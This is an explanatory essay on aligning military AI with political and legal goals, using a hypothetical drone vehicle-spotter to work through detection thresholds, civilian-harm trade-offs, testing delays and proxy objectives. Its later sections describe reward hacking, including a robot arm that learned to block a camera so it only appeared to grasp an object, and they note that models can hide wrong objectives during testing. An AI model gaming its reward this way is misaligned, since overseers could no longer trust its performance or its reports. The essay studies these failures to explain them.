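# Aligning Military AI with Human Goals: Security, Safety, Efficiency and Battlefield Effectiveness

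## What it means to align a military AI system with human goals

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as finding objects in images, recommending which of them to attack, steering a drone after its radio link has failed, or drafting a plan. Most of it is now based on machine learning, in which engineers adjust a model on examples until its outputs are good enough, rather than writing out the rules. Alignment is the degree to which such a system pursues the objectives its legitimate users intend. Whether those objectives are good is a separate question, though writers on the subject often conflate the two.

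### The goals and who holds them

National security is the protection of a state and its people from attack and coercion. Citizens want this and governments act on it for them, though a government can mistake its own survival for the country's. Citizens also want prosperity, meaning incomes, trade and a working economy, which armed forces protect and depend on for funding. Battlefield effectiveness is how well a force achieves its military objectives against an opponent, and it matters most directly to commanders and their soldiers. Efficiency is the result per unit of money, labour or time, and it matters to treasuries and to commanders who are short of people.

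Safety, the avoidance of unintended harm, is the most widely shared goal. Soldiers want it for themselves, and so do civilians in the war zone, who usually cannot vote in the state flying drones above them. When President Trump ordered faster military adoption of AI in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks to US troops, allies and partners (Gallego, 2026). The questions his office published covered friendly fire, civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons.

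An incident that involved no AI shows what safety means to a soldier and a commander. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts placed the enemy close by, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Everyone involved wanted the right thing. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but still argues against letting a machine make the decision to fire in close ground combat.

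Some of these goals are ends and others are means. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the rescue of the two-person crew of an F-15E lost over Iran in April 2026 took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. Nobody would do that to improve results per dollar. The crew's safety was an end, whereas efficiency is only a way of getting more of one's ends from the same budget. (How the goals trade off against each other is a subject of its own.)

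Philosophers call a choice instrumentally rational when it serves the chooser's ends, whatever those ends are. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz applied much the same standard to war in *On War* (1832). He argued that war continues politics by other means, so military action makes sense only if it serves a political purpose. A drone force that destroys a thousand trucks a month is a rational instrument only if losing the trucks moves the enemy towards what the state wants.

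### From political aim to effect

A political purpose goes through several translations before it results in a destroyed truck. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a country under invasion uses AI to spot vehicles in drone video.

1. The political aim is to make the invader withdraw while keeping the support of allies and of the population in the occupied area.
2. The strategy is to starve the invader's forward brigades of fuel and ammunition.
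3. The orders tell a drone unit to destroy military supply trucks on one highway for ten days. The rules of engagement, which state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, require positive identification of each truck and forbid strikes near a hospital.
4. The technical specification asks for software that finds at least 95% of military trucks in daylight video and wrongly flags no more than 2% of other vehicles.
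5. The trained system is a neural network, a large set of numerical parameters that engineers have adjusted on labelled footage until it meets those figures.
6. The operator sees the video with boxes drawn around some vehicles, and decides which to report for attack.
7. The effect is a destroyed vehicle, with whatever follows for the enemy's supplies, for people nearby and for the political aim.

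Each step restates the previous one in different terms, and some details are lost. The specification mentions trucks but not "supply", the hospital or the ten-day limit. These omissions aren't mistakes as long as someone handles the missing parts elsewhere, for instance with a map overlay that blocks reports from around the hospital.

The percentages are more misleading. Suppose the specification requires the software to find 95% of military supply trucks and wrongly flag at most 2% of other vehicles. If the drones film 10,000 vehicles in a day, of which 100 are military supply trucks, software that exactly meets the specification finds 95 of the trucks and wrongly flags 198 other vehicles. The operator therefore sees 293 flagged vehicles, and about two thirds of them are false alarms. The contractor has met the contract, but the rules of engagement require positive identification, so the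 operator alone has to separate the trucks from the false alarms. For 95% of the flagged vehicles to be trucks, the specification would have to allow only about 5 false alarms among the 9,900 other vehicles, a rate roughly forty times stricter. This problem arises without bad intentions or a malfunction, because the specification limits the share of civilian vehicles that are wrongly flagged, while the commander cares about the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian.

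The law of armed conflict applies along the whole chain, and three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes taking feasible steps to verify a target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three duties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

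Labelling an object in an image "truck" does little to establish whether attacking it would be lawful. A civilian lorry carrying shells can be a military objective, while a military ambulance carrying wounded soldiers is protected. Proportionality depends on who is near the truck and on how its loss would affect the enemy, and the image does not show that effect. The legal duties also bind states and people, not software, so someone must be able to carry them out.

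### Kinds of system

The vehicle-spotter as described is recognition software, which takes in an image, sound or signal and outputs a label. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, by Browne of the US Air Force and Bailey of the National Intelligence University (2025), puts it under perception, alongside software for planning and control (such as a route-finder for a robotic vehicle), for prediction (such as of mechanical failures) and for advising commanders. Recognition software's output can usually be checked against a right answer, but the software can still fail badly outside the conditions of its training. The paper gives the examples of a target recogniser that excels in clear weather but fails in fog, and a vision model trained mostly on desert that struggles in jungle.

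A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. If the unit adds software that sorts the flagged trucks by importance, it is now using a decision-support system. This change is significant because a truck's importance, unlike whether it is a truck, depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. The software therefore needs a stand-in for that purpose, such as the truck's size or its distance from the front.

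An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The governing US document is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War by the US government since 2025; hereafter "the Pentagon"). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the Pentagon distinguishes this category from two others. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and attack targets itself while a person watches and can step in.

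The boundaries between kinds of military AI depend on what a system is permitted to do as much as on its engineering. Anduril, a US arms maker, markets its Altius drones as able to complete a mission under supervision, but according to its chief executive in 2023, the operator still had to approve each engagement. In practice, that requirement makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. The same vehicle-spotting network could also be used in an analyst's software or in a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and dives into it.

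"Specific target group" is also ambiguous. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks in the area, or whether anyone can still be said to have selected them.

Whether fully autonomous weapons are in use depends on the source and on how strictly the term is defined. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. Just Security also cites the V2U, a Russian munition that can reportedly select and engage targets with no operator link. CSIS states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, with the V2U coming closest, but says a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully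 autonomous systems. The safer reading is that Russia has a weapon capable of full autonomy, but that how often it operates unaided is not publicly established.

Developers train general-purpose language models on enormous amounts of text, and the same model can summarise a week of drone reports, translate an intercept or draft an order. These models have no fixed specification of the kind in step 4, because users write a new one in ordinary words with each request. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. An agent is a program that uses a general-purpose language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps with outside tools. An agent in the drone unit might search the video archive, find a pattern of night convoys, propose an ambush point and send drones to look.

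Directive 3000.09 does not obviously cover that last case. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents belong in the Pentagon's categories. CSIS argues that the directive's test is functional, so software that picks targets and directs weapons at them should count as an autonomous weapon even though it runs only on a server. That seems like the right reading of "select and engage", but it would also bring much command software under rules that officials wrote with munitions in mind.

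### What the official definitions cover

Gallego was responding to a June 2026 White House order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its purposes include protecting US troops, minimising harm to civilians and staying technically ahead of adversaries. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines those four properties but not alignment. Definitions of alignment appear in the AI lexicon of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, in the work of outside researchers such as Browne and Bailey, and in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

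| Term | Defined by | Meaning, in short | Applied to the vehicle-spotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | White House | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Does it find the trucks in clear daylight, every day? |
| Robustness | White House | Keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Does it still find them in fog? |
| Steerability | White House | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Can engineers make it look for fuel tankers instead? |
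| Controllability | White House | People can monitor operation and outcomes, and correct them | Can the unit notice bad boxes and stop them? |
| Alignment | Chief Digital and AI Office | Whether a generative model represents human preferences or values | Does not apply: the software generates no content |
| Alignment | Browne and Bailey | Consistency with commanders' goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement | Does it serve the order and stay within the rules? |
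| Alignment | CNAS | Pursues the intended objectives | Is it looking for military trucks, or for something that resembled them in training? |

Steerability is the closest concept to alignment, but a system that can be steered toward the right goals may still be pursuing the wrong ones. The definition also doesn't specify who sets the objectives, so software that a thief has stolen and redirected is still fully steerable.

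The lexicon's entry has a different weakness. It refers to "human preferences or values" without specifying whose. The entry comes from a keyword list for BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models, and its wording may be adequate for a chatbot. But people on both sides of a war have preferences, including the driver of the truck, who wants the software to miss it. The entry also covers only generative AI, which leaves out most of the systems that currently find targets. Yet alignment already matters in Pentagon policy. CNAS quotes the department's January 2026 AI strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

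CNAS's narrower usage usefully separates misalignment from two other problems, unreliability and compromise. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery was unreliable because it had the right objective but failed to achieve it. If an enemy tampers with the vehicle-spotter so that it ignores trucks with a certain marking, the system is compromised. A misaligned system has learned to look for the wrong thing, perhaps any vehicle driving in a column, because only military trucks did so in the training footage. The distinction matters because making an unreliable system more capable tends to help, while a more capable misaligned system may only become better at finding the wrong targets. A later section explains how training goes wrong in this way.

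### Doing what is intended, and intending what is good

In the narrow sense, a military AI system is aligned if it does what its legitimate users intend. The broad sense also requires that what they intend is good. Browne and Bailey's definition mixes the two, since it includes both commanders' goals and ethical constraints as though they could not conflict.

A military AI system can satisfy all four definitions of alignment while being used to break the law. Suppose an invaded country recovers its territory and its government decides to drive a minority out of a border district. A drone unit receives an order to attack any vehicle on the road out, and engineers adjust the software to flag every car. The software does so day and night, even in fog, and stops when told to. It is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it does exactly what its users intend, but the attacks are war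 crimes. The White House separately requires AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable law.

A milder failure is probably more common. The original order was lawful, and the software might carry it out perfectly even though the strategy behind it was mistaken, because the invader had switched to supplying its brigades by rail. Citizens also disagree in good faith about which goals to pursue, and testing a model will not settle their disputes. A White House memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, dismisses its assurances on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

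If alignment is defined narrowly, as following orders, engineers can test for it, and people who disagree about a war can still agree on whether a machine did what it was told. The narrow definition also keeps responsibility for orders with the people who gave them. But armies require more than obedience from human soldiers, who must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. That duty limits what governments can do, though unreliably, and replacing soldiers with software that is aligned only in the narrow sense would remove the limit.

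A military AI system built to restrain its users may do so when it should not. CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing by a model as one form misalignment could take, and a commander cannot plan around a system that may object mid-operation. The values that AI companies commonly train into public models also do not transfer well. Those companies have focused on making models helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military work involves withholding information from people without clearance, deceiving an enemy and using force only against legitimate targets. CNAS concludes that a military model must do such things when, and only when, someone with authority has approved them, which is harder to train than a general disposition to be harmless. Someone must also decide who has that authority, and for which acts.

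## How the goals trade off against each other

Even when a military AI system does exactly what its users intend, they face a hard choice about how to balance battlefield effectiveness, safety and efficiency. The trade-off frontier is the set of options where improving on one goal means giving up some of another. An option inside the frontier is wasteful, because another available option does better on at least one goal and no worse on the rest. Any large organisation does some of its work inside the frontier, so an apparent conflict between safety and effectiveness is sometimes the result of bad management rather than a real trade-off.

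### A detector with two settings

In the earlier hypothetical example, the drone unit's software scores every object in the footage by how closely it resembles a military vehicle, and flags those that score above a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the software flags more military objects but also more civilian ones. Suppose a day's footage contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. With a low threshold, the software finds 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, giving 90 correct flags and 198 false ones. With a high threshold, it finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.2%, giving 70 correct flags and about 20 false ones.

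The unit can also have analysts check each flag before anyone acts on it. Suppose each check takes five minutes, and checking removes 80% of the false flags but also 5% of the correct ones.

| Option | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose setting, no checks | 90 | 198 | 31% | none |
| Loose setting, checks | 86 | 40 | 68% | 24 hours |
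| Strict setting, no checks | 70 | 20 | 78% | none |
| Strict setting, checks | 67 | 4 | 94% | 7.5 hours |

Each of these options beats every other on at least one measure, so choosing between them means deciding which goal to sacrifice. The loose setting without checks finds the most military vehicles and takes no checking time, but it is the least safe. Switching to the strict setting without checks avoids 178 false flags but reduces effectiveness, because it misses 20 more military vehicles. Keeping the loose setting and checking every flag avoids 158 false flags. This mainly reduces efficiency, by adding 24 hours of work, though the analysts also wrongly dismiss four or five military vehicles. The strict setting with checks is the safest, but it takes 7.5 hours of work and misses about a quarter of the military vehicles that the loose setting would have found.

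A headquarters with a room full of analysts would probably keep the loose setting and check everything. A platoon with one tired operator can't.

Spending 24 hours on checks reduces effectiveness as well as adding to the wage bill. If one analyst works through all 288 flags, they reach the last truck a full day after the software found it, and by then it has probably unloaded. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington where critics raised this mismatch between the speed of the software and the speed of human checking. Unless the unit pays for more analysts, a commander either lets targets go or shortens the check. If a two-minute check removes only half the false flags, the loose setting leaves 99 of them instead of 40. Even the 80% figure is generous for the last flag, given fatigue and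 automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Moving along the frontier and pushing it outward

Changing the threshold moves the unit along the frontier, which takes seconds and no money but always gives something up. Better sensors, data or training can push the frontier outward. Suppose engineers fit thermal cameras and retrain the detector on footage from this front, so that it finds 90% of military objects while wrongly flagging only 0.2% of the others. It now produces 90 correct flags and about 20 false ones. Even without analysts, that beats the loose setting with checks on every measure in the table. If analysts do check the flags, about nine hours of work leaves 86 correct flags and 4 false ones.

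A better detector can improve both safety and effectiveness, but the cameras and labelled footage it requires cost money, and the unit fights with the old detector until the new one arrives. If the budget counts as well, this is partly another trade-off. It is usually a much better one than adjusting the threshold, because the unit pays once and benefits every day for as long as conditions at the front stay roughly the same.

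It can be hard to tell from outside whether an organisation has eased the trade-off between speed and safety or only given up safety for speed, because both shorten the schedule. In its April 2026 AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) promises "agile cybersecurity and validation processes built for the speed of AI". If testers who used to need six weeks now need one and find the same faults, the frontier has moved outward, and the Air Force has gained speed without losing safety. If they need one week because they run a sixth of the tests, the Air Force has only moved along the frontier, gaining speed by giving up safety.

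The Pentagon's changes to its work on civilian harm may also have traded safety for efficiency. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant would improve efficiency if it let a smaller staff do the job equally well, but if the work got worse, the savings came at the expense of safety. Losing the database will probably make it harder to tell which happened.

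### Safety as a price and safety as a limit

The detector table doesn't settle which option to choose, because it gives no way to compare a missed military truck with a wrongly flagged civilian one. One method is to set a price. The unit scores each option as

correct flags − w × false flags

where w is the number of military objects it would give up to avoid one false flag, and picks the highest score. Leave analysts' time aside for the moment. If w is below about 0.03, so that finding one more military object is worth 35 or more false flags, the loose setting without checks wins. Between 0.03 and about 0.53 the loose setting with checks wins, and above that the strict setting with checks. The strict setting without checks never wins at any value of w, and becomes attractive only once analysts' time has a price too.

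Giving civilian harm a weight, w, is explicit and consistent. Two units with the same w will treat civilians the same way, and an outsider can look at w and object to it. But a large enough military gain can always outweigh the harm to civilians. Suppose a unit sets w at 1 and so runs the strict setting with checks. Then it learns that the 100 military objects are missile launchers, each worth forty times as much as a truck. This has the same effect as cutting w to 0.025, so by this method the unit should switch straight to the loose setting with no checks, flagging 198 civilian objects instead of 4.

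If the unit instead sets a limit of, say, 30 false flags, it first rules out every option that exceeds the limit and then chooses the most effective one left, which is the strict setting without checks. The loose setting remains ruled out no matter how valuable the targets become.

The law of armed conflict treats most civilian protection as a limit on military action. The US military's Law of War Manual allows forces to do what they need to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, but only by lawful means. The legal scholar Ray Murphy finds much of the manual's language broad and imprecise, but he notes that it explicitly rules out using military necessity to justify acts that the law of war prohibits. Targeting civilians is unlawful however large the military advantage.

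Other duties are less clear-cut. Proportionality is a limit, but applying it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify targets, which depends partly on time and equipment. When they can choose between several targets of similar military value, treaty law also requires them to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. That rule forbids a commander to stay inside the frontier when doing so puts civilians at needless risk.

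In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, announced the revision in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). She added that the law does not prevent commanders from making timely decisions in good faith on the information they have. The duty therefore allows for honest mistakes, but commanders must still consider whether a target is protected.

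These duties don't set a permitted false-alarm rate. They apply to each attack, so a good average over a day's flags doesn't make any particular strike lawful. With the loose setting and no checks, a unit that fired at everything the software flagged would hit civilian objects two times out of three. Even with the strict setting and checks, when 94% of the flags are correct, the unit still has to consider what it can feasibly learn about each vehicle.

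When officials choose their own cap on false flags, they seem to be setting an implicit exchange rate between false flags and military objects. Tightening the cap from 40 false flags to 4 means the unit gives up 19 military objects, or about one for every two false flags avoided. Officials should work out this rate before choosing a cap. But a cap also changes who can reopen the question. If officers instead weighed false flags against a target's estimated value, a high enough estimate would always justify the strike, and the officer who makes the estimate is often the one who wants to strike.

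Officials face the same choice when they decide whether a system is ready to field. Browne and Bailey propose five criteria: alignment, justified confidence (evidence from testing), governance, data readiness and human readiness. They would require a system to meet a minimum standard on each one. A system that scored 90 out of 100 on four criteria but 20 on alignment would therefore fail, whereas it might well pass if officials averaged the scores, because its average would be 76.

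Browne and Bailey concede that heavy constraints may make a system less effective, because rule-based checks can block creative solutions. They accept this because misaligned behaviour could be catastrophic. They don't say how strict the checks should be, and they expect the tolerable error rate to depend on the use. A 5% error rate may be acceptable in software that only makes recommendations but unacceptable in software that controls a lethal weapon.

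### What a month's delay costs and saves

Making military AI safer can also delay its deployment. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told its staff that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The Navy repeated those words in its own strategy in July, according to *Navy CTO*, GovCIO Media & Research's interview with the service's chief technology officer.

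The claim ranks two risks without naming a system, so it helps to put in some numbers. Suppose one more month of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 4%, and that a month without the system costs 5, in whatever units the planner uses for losses. If a failure would cost 50, the extra month lowers the expected loss from 5 to 2. The delay saves 3 and costs 5, so the force should field the system now. If a failure would cost 200, the expected loss falls from 20 to 8. The delay saves 12 and still costs only 5, so the force should wait. In general, waiting pays when

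drop in the chance of failure × loss from a failure > cost of the delay

and with these figures the two sides balance at a loss of about 83.

The claim is therefore true of only some systems. Software that schedules truck repairs is probably well below the balance point, and software that picks targets in a city is probably well above it. The Pentagon had 378 AI uses as of February, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The uses the office examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. A single ranking of the two risks is unlikely to be right for all 378.

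Delay can cause large losses, however. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao wrote that US naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies during 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). For a ship under such attack, the loss from a month without better software for spotting incoming drones might be 15 instead of 5. Fielding the software now would then be right even with a possible loss of 200, because the delay would reduce the expected loss by only 12.

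A force also learns things from early fielding that it can't learn from testing, and the Navy argues in its strategy that the side that learns and adapts faster will dominate in a long war. A blunt instruction to hurry may also correct officials' bias toward caution, since superiors tend to blame them for a system that fails and seldom for one that arrives late.

But a blunt instruction discourages caution equally everywhere, including where it was justified. The Department of War strategy also tells staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", which means assuming that delay does as much harm as it would in wartime, whether or not there is a war. That was accurate for ship defences in 2026. For a system meant for a conflict that might come in five years, a month's delay probably does much less harm, although a force can't know in advance which month's delay will matter, and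 rivalry with other states makes delay more harmful.

Estimates of the probabilities, such as 10% or 4%, are even less reliable for a new AI system. CNAS warns that misalignment can stay invisible during development, because a wrong objective may produce correct-looking behaviour until conditions change. If a month of ordinary tests would only cut the chance of failure from 10% to 9%, and failure would mean a loss of 200, waiting would reduce the expected loss by only 2 and wouldn't be worth it. But the force would then be fielding a system with an expected loss of 20, so it might do better to build different tests or not field the system at all. Further testing also brings diminishing returns. If a second month would cut the chance of failure from 4% to 2%, it would save 4 and cost 5, so the force should delay by only one month.

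The force has some control over the possible loss. For example, it can let a new system draft plans but not execute them, which keeps the loss nearer 50 than 200 while testing continues. CNAS observes that organisations generally restrict what AI systems can access and do, and that pressure to relax these restrictions grows as the systems become more capable. The possible loss rises if every unit depends on the same model, because one fault could appear everywhere at once and no unit could cover for another. CNAS suggests that agencies with sensitive uses consider buying from at least two independent developers.

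The calculation also adds up losses as though they all fell on the same people. A month's delay mostly hurts the force's own troops, while a targeting failure may mostly hurt civilians. If the failure would be an unlawful attack, a planner can't legally justify it by the benefits of speed. The board that the Pentagon's strategy created to remove barriers can't waive requirements set by statute, but it may waive others, including testing rules that the Pentagon wrote for itself.

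### Whether safety helps or hinders effectiveness

Many people in defence think that safety largely makes up for any loss of effectiveness, time or money, because troops use systems they trust. GAO cites the Pentagon's 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which presented responsible AI as a way to build trust, overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. The January 2026 strategy kept the term "responsible AI" but shifted the emphasis to models that are "objective" and free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. GAO still makes the earlier argument, and so does CNAS. CNAS argues that frontier models were until recently not capable enough for the most consequential military work, but that as they improve, trust becomes the main constraint and the advantage goes to whoever can deploy systems they can rely on.

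The detector example shows how this could happen. Suppose operators notice that two thirds of the loose setting's flags are false and start ignoring half of all its flags, more or less at random. They then act on only 45 of the military objects. If they trust the strict setting enough to act on 95% of its flags, they act on 66 or 67. The strict setting is then more effective even though it finds fewer targets, and the loose setting becomes more effective again only if operators act on at least 74% of its flags. Browne and Bailey argue more generally that even a highly advanced targeting assistant is useless if operators distrust its recommendations and ignore them.

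Safety can also help a military in ways unrelated to trust. A missile that hits a civilian lorry can't be used against a military target, and friendly fire reduces the number of soldiers able to fight. Civilian deaths can make a state lose the allies or local support it needs to achieve its political aim. Krass's announcement for the Lieber Institute described lawful conduct as furthering military success.

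Senior officers seem to have taken a similar view of the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that they advised Hegseth to keep the programme but he cut it. Officers answer for results in battle, so their advice is some evidence that the programme wasn't hindering operations. US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and part of the programme may be restored because of the blowback. The deaths don't by themselves show that the cuts were to blame, since US forces were also fighting Iran for part of that time.

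The argument from trust is incomplete, though, because troops can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Browne and Bailey note that people have both over-trusted and under-trusted military automation. Commanders can also get troops to use a system more without making it safer. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Good training may well teach people when to doubt an agent, but it doesn't change the agent itself.

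Operators judge a system by the failures they see. They notice false alarms and fire on their own side, but they may never learn that a lorry they reported belonged to a civilian. The need for operators' trust therefore gives a force a good reason to protect its own troops from its software, but a much weaker reason to protect anyone else. The Pathway and CNAS also rest their case more on reasoning than on measurement. A direct test would give some units a safer version of a tool and similar units a less safe one, then record how often each group used it and with what results.

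Some researchers think a common form of safety holds forces back. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) criticise "meaningful human control", a widely discussed principle for how people should supervise autonomous systems. They think it assumes machines with little autonomy and supervisors who micromanage them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which the commander states the intent, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leaves the execution to machines, much as many Western officers already do with subordinates.

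For the drone unit, that could mean dropping the five-minute checks and fixing the area, hours and vehicle types in advance. This would save the unit 24 hours, but false flags would rise from 40 back towards 198 unless the software could apply those constraints about as well as the analysts weeded out errors. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imagined scenario, not a trial, and they judge that machines can meet several of the principles behind this style of command only in some contexts.

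Much of this disagreement arises because people have different situations in mind. Safety and effectiveness support each other when a force can still improve both, when the errors also waste ammunition or kill its own troops, or when distrust keeps a capable system switched off. They conflict when there is no time to check, and when the harm falls on people whose deaths have no military or political consequences for the force. The conflict also grows as a system gets safer. In the detector example, the unit gives up four or five military objects to cut the false flags from 198 to 40, and another 19 to cut them from 40 to 4. An enemy who knows where the limit is can force the unit to give up more by parking launchers beside a school.

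## From a commander's intent to a machine's objective

Choosing a detector setting only helps if the software scores the right thing. Engineers have to translate the commander's intent into training examples and a formula that scores a neural network's output, because nobody can give the network an order directly.

### How an order becomes a number

To train the drone unit's vehicle-spotter, someone first writes labelling instructions, such as "mark every military truck", and labellers draw boxes on thousands of video frames. The network then estimates the probability that each object is a military truck, and a loss function penalises disagreement with the labels. A common penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. For a military truck, the penalty is 0.05 if the network gives a probability of 0.95, and 3.0 if it gives 0.05. The training software adjusts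 every parameter slightly to lower the average penalty, then repeats this many thousands of times.

That formula counts a fuel tanker the same as a truck full of laundry, and a false alarm on a tractor the same as one on an ambulance. Engineers can add weights for such differences, but only for the ones they think of.

Software that has to choose actions, rather than label data, often needs reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A commander's intent to "starve the forward brigades without losing the support of our allies" might become a reward of one point per truck destroyed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards, attributes this exploitation partly to reducing complex human aims to a single number or a pass-or-fail check.

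An objective that awards a point for each truck destroyed omits the commander's unstated assumptions. For example, no human would need to be told that a captured truck driven by friendly troops doesn't count. The objective also omits context, such as that a bridge is down this week, so civilian lorries are using a highway that normally only the army uses. Most importantly, it omits why the commander wanted the trucks destroyed.

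### How officers fill the gaps

Orders to people have the same gaps, and armies cope with them through mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and leaves them to choose the method. A lieutenant told only to hit trucks on the highway might keep watching it after the enemy has switched to a farm road. If the order adds "so that the forward brigades run out of fuel," the lieutenant knows to go after the trucks on the farm road.

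This works because the lieutenant brings a great deal that the order leaves out, including years of training, some knowledge of the law and a sense of what the commander would find appalling. Subordinates also commonly explain their plans to the commander before acting, which catches misunderstandings.

Language models make it possible to give machines something like a commander's intent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) cites a $100 million prize from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that would let people direct groups of autonomous vehicles through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". In one of the paper's examples, a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage. The agent searches all the sensor feeds and finds that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching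 the hostage's clothes. Older software could look only for things that someone had programmed or trained it to find.

An agent of this kind can receive the purpose as well as the task, so less of the purpose is lost when an order is turned into a specification. But the agent now has to interpret that purpose. If ordered to keep control of the air over a sector, it sets its own sub-goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. Davidovic thinks that shifting initiative and interpretation to the agent makes some such agents unsuitable for lethal operations, because it leaves too little for human judgement to act on. Another problem is that although a prompt can state the commander's purpose, the model's response depends on earlier training, which had its own proxies and rewards.

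### When the proxy replaces the goal

A proxy, or measurable stand-in for a goal, can go wrong even when no machine is involved. In Vietnam, General William Westmoreland's strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Progress was hard to see on a map, so the US Army counted bodies, and an officer's count could affect his career. During Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta in 1968–69, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 10,900 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, which suggests that many of the dead were unarmed civilians. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard later surveyed army generals who had served in the war, 61% of respondents said the body count was often inflated.

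The body count was false because units reported bodies that didn't exist or weren't enemy soldiers. Even an accurate count would have been a poor guide, because North Vietnam was willing to bear far heavier losses than American planners had assumed.

The drone unit could make the second mistake even if its software reported every result accurately. Suppose it flies ten sorties a day. Loaded trucks travel at night under escort, and five in ten sorties against them succeed. Empty trucks return in daylight, and eight in ten succeed. If each truck destroyed earns one point, the software should send every drone after the empty trucks, scoring 8 instead of 5. The 50 tonnes of supplies that five loaded ten-tonne trucks were carrying then get through. Losing empty trucks does hurt later deliveries, so the proxy has some value, which is partly why people keep using proxies like it. Scoring tonnes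 instead would fix this problem but create another, since a tonne of tinned food would count as much as a tonne of shells. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, Li, Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding them only for enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating the errors of past wars of attrition.

### When the system exploits its reward

The software in the truck example did what its score described, but a system can also raise its score without doing what the score describes. CNAS recounts an experiment in which people watched a robot arm through a camera and gave feedback on its attempts to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it, which was easier than picking the object up and was still rewarded by the people watching.

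Assessing damage from the air could fail in the same way. If analysts reward an attack drone whenever the video seems to show a destroyed vehicle, training may favour targets that smoke heavily, or camera angles that hide vehicles that can still drive. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the robot arm had no concept of a human observer.

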